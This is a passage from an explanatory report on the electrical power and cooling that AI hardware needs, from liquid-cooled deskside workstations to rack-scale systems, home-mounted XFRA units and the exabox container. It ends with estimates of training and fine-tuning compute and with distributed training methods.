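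Water suits this job because a litre of it absorbs about 3,500 times as much heat as a litre of air for the same rise in temperature. The flow a cooler needs follows from:

*heat removed = flow × heat capacity per litre × temperature rise*

Water flowing at 2 litres a minute can carry away 1,400 W while warming by 10 °C, whereas air would have to flow at about 7,000 litres a minute. Water also conducts heat more than twenty times as well as still air, so it takes up heat quickly from the walls of a narrow channel. Many coolants contain glycol, which prevents corrosion and freezing, but they carry slightly less heat than pure water.

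The thin cold plates also save space. The standard 600 W RTX PRO 6000 takes up two slots on a circuit board, mainly because of its heatsink and fans. With a cold plate replacing them, it needs only one. The cooler can also lower the chip's temperature, or keep it the same with slower fans. Comino offers two sets of fans, rated at 6,200 and 3,000 revolutions per minute. Dropping from the higher speed to the lower would reduce the noise by about 16 dB, according to the rule above.

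Liquid cooling barely changes how much power a machine draws from the wall. Fans took less than a tenth of the power in the air-cooled server that Luo and colleagues measured, so even removing them all would save little. A liquid-cooled workstation still needs power for its radiator fans and pumps. Cooler chips waste slightly less current, but the cards draw nearly the same power for the same work.

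A manufacturer can also use the extra cooling to run the processor at higher power. The workstation that Corke reviewed ran a processor rated at 350 W at about 800 W for long periods. It scored 42 percent higher in a rendering test than an air-cooled Lenovo workstation with the same processor.

Supermicro advertises its DGX Station as free of "the noise and heat issues common in traditional air-cooled workstations". Liquid cooling does remove heat from the chips, but that heat still enters the room because the radiator is inside the machine and its fans blow warm air out beside the desk. StorageReview similarly credits the Comino with putting less heat into its surroundings than the large eight-accelerator servers it has tested. If so, that is because those servers draw more than 8 kW and the Comino draws less, since the cooling method doesn't change the total heat released.

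### Taking the heat out of the room

The room stays cool only if the heat leaves it, and facility liquid cooling removes the heat by piping warm coolant out. A coolant distribution unit usually sits between the servers and the building's water. HPE describes it as a liquid-to-liquid heat exchanger with a secondary loop. The two liquids exchange heat through metal walls without mixing, so the building's water never flows past the chips.

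*Hotter Than a Hot Tub* (Parker, 2026), an NVIDIA blog post, describes the company's Rubin-generation servers as entirely liquid-cooled, with no fans. They accept coolant at up to 45 °C. Using warm coolant saves energy because outdoor air at 35 °C can cool a 45 °C liquid in a large radiator, without refrigeration. Parker calls this a "closed loop" because the coolant recirculates. The same term is used for workstation cooling loops, which release their heat into the room.

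According to Lenovo Press, facility cooling also eliminates fan power in the server enclosure, reduces air conditioning in the room, and lets the owner use the heat to warm buildings in winter.

A private owner could apply the same principle by putting a radiator outdoors. Removing 5.7 kW with a 10 °C temperature difference takes about 8 litres of coolant a minute, which can pass through a wall in two hoses the width of a garden hose. An air duct would have to move about 1,700 cubic metres an hour to remove the same heat at that temperature difference. The coolant loop would need a stronger pump, maintenance and, in a cold climate, antifreeze, so an ordinary split air conditioner, with its noisy half outside, is more practical for most people. Some owners may find it easier to put the computer in a garage or basement and use it over the home network.

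### The DGX Station

NVIDIA's DGX Station shows how much computing hardware can run on one ordinary American circuit with closed-loop cooling. According to ServeTheHome, NVIDIA designs and sells the circuit board with the main chips and memory, and companies including ASUS, Dell, Gigabyte, HP, MSI and Supermicro build the case, power supply and cooling around it. The station's GB300 "superchip" combines one Blackwell Ultra accelerator with a 72-core processor. The accelerator has 252 GB of fast memory and can also use the processor's 496 GB of slower memory. The original plan was for 288 GB of fast memory, and ServeTheHome suspects that NVIDIA is using partly defective chips with seven of their eight memory stacks working.

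Vendors disagree about how the DGX Station GB300 is cooled. Petronella Hardware's sales page, *DGX Station GB300*, describes it as air-cooled. NVIDIA's datasheet doesn't specify a cooling method, so each manufacturer chooses its own. Supermicro (2026) specifies closed-loop liquid cooling. HotHardware's *Hands-On* reports that Dell's version has a custom ethylene glycol loop, in a case Dell also uses for its Alienware gaming computers. HP's version is also liquid-cooled, according to StorageReview's *HP ZGX Fury Is Now Orderable*. Petronella may be describing another company's version, but nothing from these three manufacturers supports its description.

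The best thermal evidence is StorageReview's *MSI XpertStation WS300 Review*. Cold plates on the accelerator, the processor, the processor's memory and the network adapter carry heat to two radiators, each long enough for three 120-millimetre fans. MSI rates the loop for 1,400 W from the two main chips. In testing, the accelerator peaked at 71 °C and the processor at 65 °C while the accelerator drew 1,292 W, more than twice a 600 W graphics card's rating. The accelerator's peak is well below the temperatures at which cards usually throttle. StorageReview tested the machine remotely, on MSI's premises, and gives neither the room temperature nor a noise reading.

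Bizon's noise measurement partly fills the gap, because its workstation has the same rated cooling as MSI's and a case of the same height and width. Bizon also reports an average GPU temperature of 86 °C under load, compared with 71 °C in StorageReview's test. The difference is most likely because Bizon ran a graphics benchmark on an added RTX PRO 6000 card with its own air cooler, and measured that card.

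According to StorageReview, a program called vsloshd monitors the power draw of the GB300 and any added graphics card and shifts the machine's power budget between them. The card has priority, so when it needs more power, the program lowers the GB300's cap before raising the card's. A 600 W card at full load would leave at most 1,000 W for everything else in the machine.

At its full wall draw of about 1,700 W, the machine releases about 5,800 BTU of heat per hour into the room. In North America, Supermicro requires a 20 A outlet, which many offices and bedrooms lack, although it advertises in the same document that the machine uses "conventional office power outlets".

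The memory total of 748 GB is also misleading, because only part of it is fast. Kimi K2.5's published files, at 550 to 600 GB, would fit, but more than half of the model would have to sit in the slower memory. In StorageReview's tests, MiniMax M2.7, which takes up 125 GB and fits entirely in the fast memory, ran at 193 tokens per second for one user, while GLM-5.2, which at 433 GB does not fit, ran at 36. The GLM-5.2 figure is a best case, because the reviewers used speculative decoding, in which the software guesses several tokens ahead and the model checks them together, and they set the test to accept a fixed number of guesses. O'Beirne's pruned version of GLM-5.2 ran at about 80 tokens per second on four graphics cards, entirely from fast memory.

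Two stations can be linked for a total of just under 1.5 TB, which still isn't quite enough for Kimi K3's 1.56 TB of files. The pair would put about 3.4 kW of heat into the room.

### The Comino Grando

The Comino Grando needs far more power than an ordinary American outlet can supply. StorageReview tested a version with eight 600 W RTX PRO 6000 cards, which have 768 GB of fast memory in total. Comino, a liquid-cooling specialist, replaces each card's heatsink with a copper cold plate that also covers the memory and voltage regulators. This makes the cards thin enough to fit side by side, each in a single slot.

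The coolant passes through a central manifold to the cards and the processor, then to one large radiator at the back with three 140-millimetre fans, which move up to 1,000 cubic metres of air an hour. The main memory and drives are still air-cooled, so Comino turns the circuit board around to give them the coldest air.

The eight cards can draw 4,800 W. With a 360 W processor, about 200 W for the other parts and a 94 percent efficient supply, the machine would draw about 5.7 kW from the wall. StorageReview did not publish a measurement of the wall draw. At 240 V, 5.7 kW is about 24 A, just within the continuous limit of a 30 A circuit. At 120 V, each of the four power supplies delivers 1,000 W, half its output at 240 V, and their combined 4,000 W is too little to run eight cards at full power.

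At a wall draw of 5.7 kW, the machine releases 19,400 BTU of heat per hour. With all three fans at full speed, the air would leave the machine about 17 °C warmer than it entered. An air conditioner would draw almost 2 kW to remove that heat from the room. Without one, the closed room in the earlier example would exceed the Comino's 38 °C operating limit in well under an hour.

Comino rates the cooling system at 6.5 kW, but only with intake air at 20 °C. A radiator removes less heat as the air gets closer to the coolant's temperature. If the coolant can safely reach 60 °C, the system could remove about 3.6 kW with air at 38 °C, which is less than the eight cards produce. On that assumption, the machine could run at full power only up to an intake temperature of about 28 °C. StorageReview says it runs eight cards without throttling anywhere between 3 and 38 °C, but the upper end of that range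 is doubtful at full load, and StorageReview publishes no chip temperatures to support the claim.

The machine's main advantage over the DGX Station is that all 768 GB is fast. The published version of Kimi K2.5 would fit with more than 160 GB left for conversations. StorageReview instead tested MiniMax M2.5, which has 230 billion parameters, with several copies of the coding agent Claude Code working in parallel. A single session ran at 67.3 tokens per second, and eight simultaneous sessions ran at 38.7 each, so one machine could serve a small team of programmers.

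It is less clear whether the team could sit next to it. StorageReview considers it quiet enough for a start-up's office or a corner of an open workspace, but reports more than 70 dB at full speed. Puget Systems' *Liquid-Cooled GPU Servers* describes the same family of machines as much quieter than air-cooled servers but still "too loud for an open office". Puget Systems' judgement deserves more weight because it sells these machines and has no reason to exaggerate their noise.

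Smaller versions can be much quieter. Corke tested one with two cards and slower fans and found the noise acceptable in its normal mode. The "super silent" mode was impressively quiet and reduced rendering speed by only 3.5 percent, while the loudest mode was hardly faster than normal. But this test loaded a processor that drew about 800 W, so it is weak evidence of how loud a machine would be if it had to remove seven times as much heat.

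Puget Systems recommends a server closet with adequate power and ventilation. Without ventilation, a closet with 5 cubic metres of air would at first warm by almost 1 °C per second. The owner would need either an air conditioner in the closet or a duct with a powerful fan.

### Leaks, pump failures and servicing

A liquid loop adds ways for a computer to fail. If coolant leaks onto a live circuit board, it can short the board and destroy cards that cost thousands of dollars each. If the pump stops, the liquid in the cold plate stops carrying heat away, and the metal and liquid next to a 600 W chip warm by roughly a degree a second. The chip then has perhaps half a minute before it must throttle or shut down. A failed fan on an air-cooled card usually affects only that card, but every card in the Comino depends on the same loop.

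Comino reduces these risks with a separate controller that monitors coolant flow, coolant level and temperature, and keeps working even if the operating system crashes. According to StorageReview, the controller shuts the machine down when it detects a leak or a pump failure. A shutdown protects the hardware but interrupts an overnight job, so the owner should save the job's progress regularly.

StorageReview gives a service interval of three years. Some coolant slowly evaporates in between, so Comino recommends checking the level every three months through a window on the front, according to Corke, and includes a bottle of coolant. To replace a card, the owner twists apart two self-sealing couplings, without draining the loop. The new card must come with Comino's cold plate already fitted, so the owner can't use an ordinary card from a shop. Removing a card's original cooler would normally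 void its warranty, but Comino covers the whole machine for two years.

DGX Station owners have less access to the hardware. The reseller page *Supermicro ARS-511GD-NB-LCC*, from pi3g, quotes Supermicro calling the cooling loop "serviceable", and the processor's memory modules are replaceable. But the accelerator and processor are soldered to the board, and ServeTheHome expects any repair at that level to involve NVIDIA. When some power connectors came loose during StorageReview's test, the machine's safeguards lowered its power limit and kept it running until someone fixed them.

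Dust affects every machine because it blocks both radiator fins and heatsinks. In its manual for the original DGX Station, NVIDIA asks owners to choose a clean, well-ventilated place and leave about 12.5 cm of clearance. A tower pushed into a corner under a desk may draw its own warm exhaust back in.

### What "desktop" means

Manufacturers use "desktop" and "deskside" for machines that differ more than twentyfold in power. Size is the weakest test of whether a machine belongs in this category. The Comino takes up about 53 litres, less than the roughly 75 litres of MSI's DGX Station, but can draw more than three times as much power. Both can also go in a rack. *HP ZGX Fury Packs 748GB RAM And NVIDIA GB300 Starting At $132,000* (Leong, 2026) describes HP's DGX Station as a tower that fits under a desk or in five units of rack space.

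The larger machines need two people to lift them safely. Dell's DGX Station weighs up to 38.7 kg, and the eight-card Comino weighs 55 kg.

The reseller pi3g's *NVIDIA DGX Station GB300 compared with 4x / 8x RTX PRO 6000* uses more practical tests, judging whether a machine suits an office by its noise, power socket and shape. It finds the DGX Station suitable, but not servers with four or eight cards. Plumbing is another useful test, because a machine that needs coolant from the building can't be moved to another desk.

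| Machine | Size and weight | Noise under load | US power supply | Cooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGX Spark | 15 cm square, 1.2 kg | 37.5 dBA at 46 cm | ordinary outlet | air |
| DGX Station | 70 to 80 litres, about 40 kg | up to 55 dB at 1.8 m | 120 V, 20 A | liquid, inside the case |
| Comino Grando, eight cards | 53 litres, 55 kg | over 70 dB | 240 V, 30 A | liquid, inside the case |
| DGX B300 | about 190 litres, 168 kg | 90 dB or more, typical of its kind | 200 to 240 V, 12 inlets | air |

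The DGX Spark and the DGX Station pass all four tests, if the office has a 20 A outlet. The Comino passes on size and plumbing but fails on noise, and in the United States it also fails on power. The DGX B300 needs no plumbing either, but it belongs in a machine room because its fans move about 2,500 cubic metres of air an hour, enough to replace all the air in the example room every minute.

### Whether the outlet is now the limit

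ServeTheHome argues that the DGX Station has about as much computing power as a desktop machine can run from an American outlet. The test of MSI's version supports this, since the liquid-cooling loop kept the accelerator at 71 °C while the machine ran near its power limit. The Comino removes several times as much heat from a smaller case. Liquid cooling has therefore made the outlet, rather than the cooler, the main limit on a single free-standing machine.

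An air-cooled tower can run out of cooling or space before it runs out of power. HP (2026) sells the Z8 Fury G6i, a large tower that accepts four 300 W RTX PRO 6000 cards but only one 600 W card. Its two power supplies can together deliver 2,700 W, enough for three 600 W cards and a 350 W processor. HP doesn't explain the restriction, but heat or space is a likelier reason than power. The 600 W card blows much of its heat into the case, and HP offers an extra internal fan for cards of that type.

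Outlets in Britain and continental Europe can power a larger machine, but manufacturers sell the same 1,600 W DGX Station there as in the United States. A European owner who wants to use the rest of the outlet's capacity could choose a Comino with four cards at reduced power, which would be quieter than the eight-card version.

None of this keeps the room cooler. For short jobs, in winter, or with a suitable air conditioner, the outlet is the main limit. For a job that runs all day in a closed room without air conditioning, heat becomes the limit at a much lower power. If the owner accepts a 5 °C rise, the example room can absorb only about 375 W around the clock, roughly a quarter of what its 15 A circuit can supply.

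## Systems too large for a wall outlet, and the power that training needs

Before a machine that draws more than about 6 kW arrives, its owner has to fit the building with new high-current circuits and a separate cooling system. The largest machines also need piped coolant and an agreement with the electricity company.

### The eight-accelerator server

A company that wants to serve a large model to its staff typically buys a server with eight data-centre accelerators. One such server, NVIDIA's DGX B300, draws 15.1 kW with built-in power supplies (NVIDIA, 2025). A second version draws 14.5 kW because it takes direct current from a metal bar at the back of the rack. It saves little overall, since the rack's own power supplies lose energy converting the current.

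On an American house's 240 V supply the server would draw 63 A, and the 25 percent margin for continuous loads raises the required circuit capacity to 79 A. Larger buildings usually have three-phase power, which uses three live wires whose voltages peak in turn:

*three-phase power in watts ≈ 1.73 × volts between wires × amps per wire*

At 208 V, the server draws 42 A per wire, or 52 A with the margin. NVIDIA fits it with twelve power supplies of 3.2 kW each, so any six could carry the full load. Data centres connect half of them to one electrical feed and half to another, so the server keeps running if one fails. A private owner can do without the second feed but still needs a distribution unit with enough outlets and breakers for twelve cords.

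The load calculation for the example house showed that a 200 A service can supply this much current, but the heat is harder to deal with. The server gives off 1.5 times as much heat as central air conditioning for a whole house might remove, and its fans are very loud. An owner could put it in an outbuilding with its own air conditioner. The server and air conditioner would together draw about 20 kW.

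The next generation will rule out that arrangement for most people. *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell*, a guide from the server maker 2CRSi, puts the eight-accelerator HGX Rubin NVL8 at about 24 kW and lists liquid cooling as a requirement, so an owner will need a coolant loop as well as more power.

### Racks cooled by the building's water

The GB300 NVL72 joins 72 accelerators so closely that software can treat them as one machine. It draws up to 140 kW, almost three times what a 200 A house service can supply. Power enters through six shelves of power supplies, each of which can deliver up to 33 kW. Together they provide 198 kW, so the rack can lose one shelf and still run at full power. Lenovo specifies a three-phase, 60 A connection for each shelf. At 208 V, six of these connections could supply only 130 kW, so the owner needs the 415 V or 480 V supply of an industrial building or large office.

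Lenovo's version transfers 118 kW of heat to liquid. Removing that heat takes about 170 litres of water a minute if the water warms by 10 °C. GIGABYTE offers an in-rack coolant distribution unit that can transfer 200 kW with an approach temperature of 4 °C, meaning the coolant going to the chips is 4 °C warmer than the water arriving from the building. The building's water must also meet an industry standard for purity, because deposits and corrosion would clog the unit's narrow passages.

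An owner without a water supply can buy a "sidecar", a cabinet of radiators and fans that stands beside the rack. Supermicro (2025) rates its model at 200 kW and says it needs no facility water. The sidecar blows the heat into the room, where an air conditioner has to remove all 136 kW. Even with facility water, Lenovo's rack releases 18 kW into the air, more than the total heat of a DGX B300.

Organisations other than AI companies also own such racks. The Naval Postgraduate School, a university run by the US Navy, has commissioned one, according to NVIDIA.

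The same type of cabinet now holds the newer Rubin accelerators and draws much more power. Gigabyte's *AI DLC POD NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* lists up to 240 kW per rack, and Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* sizes the cooling for 227 kW. Supermicro sells these racks in groups of 16 with a total power allowance of 5 MW. At Gigabyte's maximum, the 16 racks would use 3.84 MW, leaving 1.16 MW for networking, storage, cooling and spare capacity.

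### Kyber, the next rack design

NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced a 600 kW rack called Kyber in March 2025. Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia's Rubin Ultra NVL576 rack expected to be 600kW* reported at the time that the rack would arrive in the second half of 2027. People still cite the 600 kW figure, but NVIDIA has since changed the design.

The version of Kyber that NVIDIA showed in March 2026 has 36 computing trays instead of 72, with four accelerators on each. Lockwood, who examined the display rack, notes that NVIDIA gave no new power figure and wonders whether it now draws 300 kW. That may be too low, because the Rubin rack draws up to 3.3 kW per accelerator, counting its share of everything else in the cabinet. At the same rate, Kyber's 144 accelerators would need up to 480 kW.

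Owners will have to wait for a firm power figure for Kyber. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026) cites a July 2026 report by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that problems with a large circuit board had delayed Kyber until 2028. The board connects the accelerators to the switches and replaces about 20,000 cables. SemiAnalysis also reported that NVIDIA had halved the number of computing dies in the accelerator planned for Kyber. NVIDIA replied only that its "roadmap is intact". In *Nvidia's Kyber NVL144 reportedly pushed back more than a year*, The Decoder expects NVIDIA to sell more racks in the existing format instead, so 240 kW is the more useful planning figure for 2027.

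Kyber will also need a different electrical supply. At the 54 V that today's racks use internally, 600 kW would require about 11,000 A and an impractical amount of copper. NVIDIA plans to distribute power at 800 V direct current, which reduces the current to 750 A. A second cabinet next to the rack converts the power. The one Lockwood saw had seven 110 kW power shelves and five battery units. The batteries protect the building's electrical equipment from sudden swings in demand, which occur in training because all the accelerators start and stop calculating together.

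| System | Accelerators | Maximum draw | Electrical supply | Cooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGX B300 | 8 | 15.1 kW | 200 to 240 V | air |
| HGX Rubin NVL8 | 8 | about 24 kW | data-centre supply | liquid required |
| GB300 NVL72 | 72 | 140 kW | three-phase, 415 or 480 V | liquid, plus 18 kW to air |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 240 kW | three-phase, 415 or 480 V | liquid |
| Kyber | 144 | 300 to 480 kW, estimated | 800 V direct current from a second cabinet | liquid |

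### Keeping the machine in someone else's building

Most owners of a single large server can rent space in a data centre instead of rebuilding their premises. In this arrangement, called colocation, the customer owns the machine and the data-centre company provides power, cooling, security and a network connection. The customer ships the server there, logs in over the internet and pays the site's staff to replace failed parts. The monthly charge usually depends on how many kilowatts the customer reserves, so an idle server can cost nearly as much to house as a busy one.

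Colocation removes the limits of the owner's building, but data centres also have power and cooling limits. Many older halls supply only 5 to 10 kW per rack, too little for one DGX B300. NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* specifies four of these servers per rack, at about 56 kW, which only a hall designed for dense equipment can support. Fewer sites can supply the coolant that a GB300 NVL72 needs to a customer's rack, so a buyer who orders the system before finding such a site may have nowhere to install it.

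The owner controls the software and can run any model, modified or not. But someone else can shut off the power, and knows the owner's name and how much power the machine uses. A person who rents accelerators from a cloud company has even less control, because the company also owns the hardware.

### A server on the side of a house

Span, a San Francisco company that makes smart electrical panels, wants to spread accelerators across thousands of homes instead of putting them in a data centre. Each of its XFRA units stands outside a house and contains 16 RTX PRO 6000 cards. Scientific American's *Could the next AI data center be attached to your house?* reports that a unit draws 12.5 kW at full power. At that level, it uses as much energy in three days as an average American household uses in a month.

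*XFRA White Paper* (Rao and Lander, 2026) describes a unit with two modules of eight cards. Each module has 768 GB of fast memory, enough for the published version of Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, so a unit could run two copies of it.

Liquid carries heat from the cards to a heat pump, which releases it outdoors. *SPAN Launches XFRA to Turn Homes Into AI Compute Infrastructure* lists the heat pump's capacity as 35,000 BTU per hour, or 10.3 kW. This is enough if the 12.5 kW includes the heat pump's own electricity use, but not if the computers alone draw that much. The 15 kWh battery could run the unit for a little over an hour.

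Span's case depends on unused capacity in the electrical service. Chris Lander, who runs the XFRA project, told Scientific American that most newer houses have a 200 A service but use only about 80 A at peak. After a 40 A safety margin, that leaves 80 A. An XFRA unit draws 52 A at 240 V, or 65 A with the margin for continuous loads, so it fits. Span's panel is the power control system that keeps the total load within the limit. According to Rao and Lander, it first draws on the battery and then, in extreme cases, slows flexible household loads such as car charging, so the computers normally have priority over the car.

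Two energy researchers doubt that homes have as much spare capacity as they appear to. Rich Brown, formerly of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, points out that utilities rely on households using power at different times. Units that run day and night would fill the periods of low demand and might create new peaks. The problem would appear first at the local transformer, which several houses share. A 50 kVA transformer might serve five to ten houses, and four XFRA units could fully load it even if the houses used no other power. Jonathan Koomey, also formerly of the laboratory, adds that homes will need more of their capacity as owners switch to electric heating and cars. He also questions whether the advantages outweigh the lower unit costs of a large data centre.

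Lander's calculation is sound for one house on one service, but it doesn't address Brown's objection about the shared grid. Span is starting with new developments, where the utility can install larger transformers from the beginning. Larger transformers would reduce the technical problem but also weaken the claim that XFRA uses existing capacity.

Arch Rao, Span's chief executive, argues that the scheme is cheaper as well as faster. Latitude Media's *Span to launch mini AI data centers for distributed at-home compute* reports his estimate that it would cost $3 million per megawatt, compared with at least $15 million for a large data centre. He also says Span could install 8,000 units, or 100 MW, in six months. At $3 million per megawatt, a 12.5 kW unit would cost $37,500, far less than sixteen professional graphics cards, so the estimate must leave out the chips. Utility Dive's *Sunrun ‘distributed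 data center’ pilot taps its home solar and battery network* (2026) quotes Benjamin Lee, a computer architect at the University of Pennsylvania, who suggests that an intermediate option, a 20 MW data centre, could offer similar benefits to the grid. He adds that valuable chips are harder to protect in private homes.

Progress has been slower than Span first planned. In April 2026, Rao and Lander expected to equip 100 homes early in the third quarter, but Scientific American later gave the date as autumn. Span already had prototypes working for paying customers. Its help page, *What is XFRA?*, still describes the project as a proof of concept and puts wider expansion in 2027. In September, Span and the home solar company Sunrun announced an expanded partnership to combine solar panels, batteries and AI hardware in new housing developments (Corbit, 2026, *Sunrun and SPAN Bring AI Compute Infrastructure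 to New Home Communities*). Sunrun also has its own pilot, using machines about the size of a small desktop computer.

Span hopes to add more than a gigawatt a year from 2027. That would take 80,000 household units a year, though the company also plans larger units for businesses.

Span controls the XFRA unit, sells its computing time and decides which jobs it runs, so the householder doesn't get a private AI server. In return for hosting the unit, the householder receives a payment or cheaper electricity and internet. It is unclear whether the equipment is free. The white paper promises installation at no cost to the homeowner, but the help page says the price of a new home will include it.

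### The exabox

Tiny Corp, which makes the tinybox, is selling a much larger machine called the exabox that the buyer would own outright. It is a 20-foot shipping container with 720 graphics cards, priced at $10 million. Buyers can reserve one with a refundable $100,000 deposit and choose AMD or NVIDIA cards, according to daily.dev's summary of a report by the hardware site Phoronix. Tiny Corp expects to ship the first ones in the second or third quarter of 2027.

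The exabox would need an estimated 500 to 600 kW. The eight-card Comino draws about 710 W per card, counting its other parts, and an XFRA unit draws 780 W per card. If the exabox's cards are similar, 720 of them would need between 510 and 560 kW. The estimate would change in proportion if the final cards have a different power rating, and the cooling equipment could add to it.

The container replaces the machine room, but the owner still needs an electrical connection. At 480 V, 550 kW is about 660 A on each of three wires. That is the full rating of about eleven 200 A house services, so the owner would need an industrial site or a new transformer. A farm or small factory might have the space but still wait months for the utility to connect it.

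### How long a training run takes

A container of this size is interesting mainly because it could train a large model from scratch. The time needed follows from:

*training time in seconds = total operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation)*

Utilisation is the fraction of the machine's peak speed that the training software achieves. It falls below 100 percent because chips wait for data from memory and from one another. A common approximation gives the total number of operations:

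*total operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens*

Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how the parameter should change. Moonshot AI trained the first Kimi K2, which has 32 billion active parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens. That works out to about 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Tiny Corp uses the same figure as its example. At one exaFLOP per second (10¹⁸ operations) and 50 percent utilisation, the exabox would do 3 × 10²⁴ operations in six million seconds, or ten weeks. The arithmetic is correct, but 50 percent is optimistic for a new machine with 720 cards. At 35 percent the run would take 14 weeks, not counting any interruptions from failed hardware.

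The next table compares other machines at 50 percent utilisation. For 8-bit calculations, NVIDIA lists 72 petaFLOPS (72 × 10¹⁵ operations per second) for the DGX B300 and 720 for the GB300 rack. The table uses half of those speeds because they appear to assume sparsity, a shortcut that skips zeros and is rarely useful in training. However, NVIDIA labels the rack's speed as not assuming sparsity. If that label is right, the table's times for both machines would halve.

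| Machine | Approximate draw | Assumed peak speed | Time for 3 × 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four 600 W cards | 3.1 kW | 4 petaFLOPS | 48 years | 1,600 years |
| XFRA unit | 12.5 kW | 16 petaFLOPS | 12 years | 400 years |
| DGX B300 | 15.1 kW | 36 petaFLOPS | 5 years | 180 years |
| GB300 NVL72 | 140 kW | 360 petaFLOPS | 6 months | 18 years |
| Exabox | about 550 kW | 1,000 petaFLOPS | 10 weeks | 6 years |

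The table makes the small machines look more capable than they are because it ignores memory. In a common method of training, each parameter needs about 16 bytes to store its value, its latest correction and a record of earlier corrections. A trillion-parameter model therefore needs 16 TB, which is most of a GB300 rack's 20 TB and about forty times the memory of a four-card workstation. The workstation could not start the run without constantly moving data to and from a drive.

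The 10²⁶ column is close to the amount of training compute leading companies use. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10²⁶ operations. He added that public estimates of these models' training compute have typically been too high.

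By these figures, a frontier training run needs well under a gigawatt. To do 10²⁶ operations in 100 days at the speed in the table, a company would need about 64 GB300 racks, which together draw 9 MW. With 16-bit numbers and 40 percent utilisation, it would need about 160 racks and 23 MW. Either installation is a large industrial project, but the New Carlisle site could power dozens of them. AI companies also need power to serve their users and to run the many experiments that precede a final training run. Kaplan still describes compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

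An exabox owner could thus repeat the training of a model like Kimi K2 but would be far behind the laboratories on newer models. Training a model with Kimi K3.1 Pro's 104 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens would take about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations. The exabox would need 14 months, and the developer would probably have released a successor by then. The owner would also need the training data and a team that knows how to use it.

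### Fine-tuning on a small machine

Fine-tuning requires much less arithmetic than training from scratch because it uses far fewer tokens. If a law firm adapted a 70-billion-parameter model using 10 million tokens of its own documents, roughly 7.5 million words, the same approximation gives 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, about 1/700,000 of the work in the Kimi K2 example. A 600 W card with a peak speed of 500 trillion 16-bit operations per second could finish in about eight hours at 30 percent utilisation. The computer would use around 8 kWh, costing $1.20 at 15 cents per kWh.

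Memory is the larger obstacle. Updating all 70 billion parameters in the usual way requires about 1.1 TB, which exceeds even the Comino's 768 GB. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, needs less memory because it leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of new ones beside them, so only the new ones need a record of corrections. The owner can also quantize the original parameters to 4 bits each, which reduces a 70-billion-parameter model to 35 GB and lets training fit on one 96 GB card. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated the combination by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter model on a single 48 GB accelerator in 24 hours.

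The same method should work for a trillion-parameter model on a machine that can hold it. Kimi K2.5's files would leave more than 160 GB free on an eight-card Comino for the new parameters and intermediate results. Because of its mixture-of-experts design, fine-tuning Kimi K2.5 on 10 million tokens would need 1.9 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than half as many as the dense 70-billion-parameter model would. However, the software for adapting such models is harder to set up, and spreading one across eight cards lowers utilisation.

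Reinforcement learning takes longer. Here the model attempts each problem many times, and the software strengthens whatever led to good answers. Generating the attempts takes most of the time. With 1,000 problems, 16 attempts at each and 20,000 tokens per attempt, the model has to write 320 million tokens. At the 2,400 tokens per second that one card reached with a small mixture-of-experts model, a single pass would take 37 hours. A larger model would be slower, and useful training may require many passes.

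A private owner can therefore use the power from one or two ordinary circuits to improve a model at a particular job or change how it responds. The result still depends heavily on how good the original developer's model was. For example, training a weak general model on ten million tokens of legal documents will not make it a strong general model.

### Training across many sites

Many small owners' machines could together have enough computing power to train a large model, but home internet connections are too slow to link them for this. The 8,000 XFRA units that Span compares to a 100 MW data centre would have 128,000 cards, which would complete 10²⁶ operations in about 18 days if they could work together at 50 percent utilisation. Rao and Lander themselves write that the largest training jobs need a single site with specialised networking.

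In the simplest form of distributed training, every site has a full copy of the model and processes different text. After each step, the sites average their proposed corrections so that all the copies stay the same:

*transfer time per step = parameters × bytes per correction ÷ network speed*

At two bytes per parameter, the corrections for a trillion-parameter model total 2 TB. Sending them over a household fibre connection of 1 gigabit per second would take about four and a half hours, compared with 40 seconds at the exabox's 400 gigabits per second. Inside a GB300 rack, each accelerator can exchange data at 1.8 TB per second, according to Supermicro, which is 14,400 times the speed of the household connection.

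Researchers have reduced this traffic by making sites communicate less often. In the best-known method, *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023), each site trains independently for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their changes. In their experiments, eight groups of accelerators communicated 500 times less than in ordinary training and produced an equally good model, though the models had at most 400 million parameters. In the trillion-parameter example, the method would cut the household connection's average delay from four and a half hours per step to 32 seconds.

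Volunteer projects have since used such methods on larger models. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, which has 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens with up to 112 accelerators on three continents. That took about 6 × 10²² operations, a fiftieth of the Kimi K2 example. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a run that anyone with suitable hardware could join, which trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. The run needed roughly 5 × 10²³ operations, eight times as many as INTELLECT-1 but only about a two-hundredth of 10²⁶.

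These projects show that models can be trained over slow internet connections, but they have not brought training to ordinary homes. INTELLECT-1's contributors provided whole servers with eight data-centre accelerators each. A site that keeps its own copy of a model needs enough memory for all the parameters and the records used to update them. For a trillion-parameter model, that is the 16 TB calculated above, far more than any household machine has. Splitting the model among households would reduce the memory each one needs, but they would have to exchange intermediate results during every training step.

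AI companies have a different reason to spread training across sites. One location may not have enough power for all the accelerators they want to use. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reports that these limits are pushing the largest clusters beyond single data centres, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell are developing networks to connect sites across regions. Google had already trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centres in 2023, and Microsoft has since built a dedicated fibre network between its AI sites in Wisconsin and Georgia.

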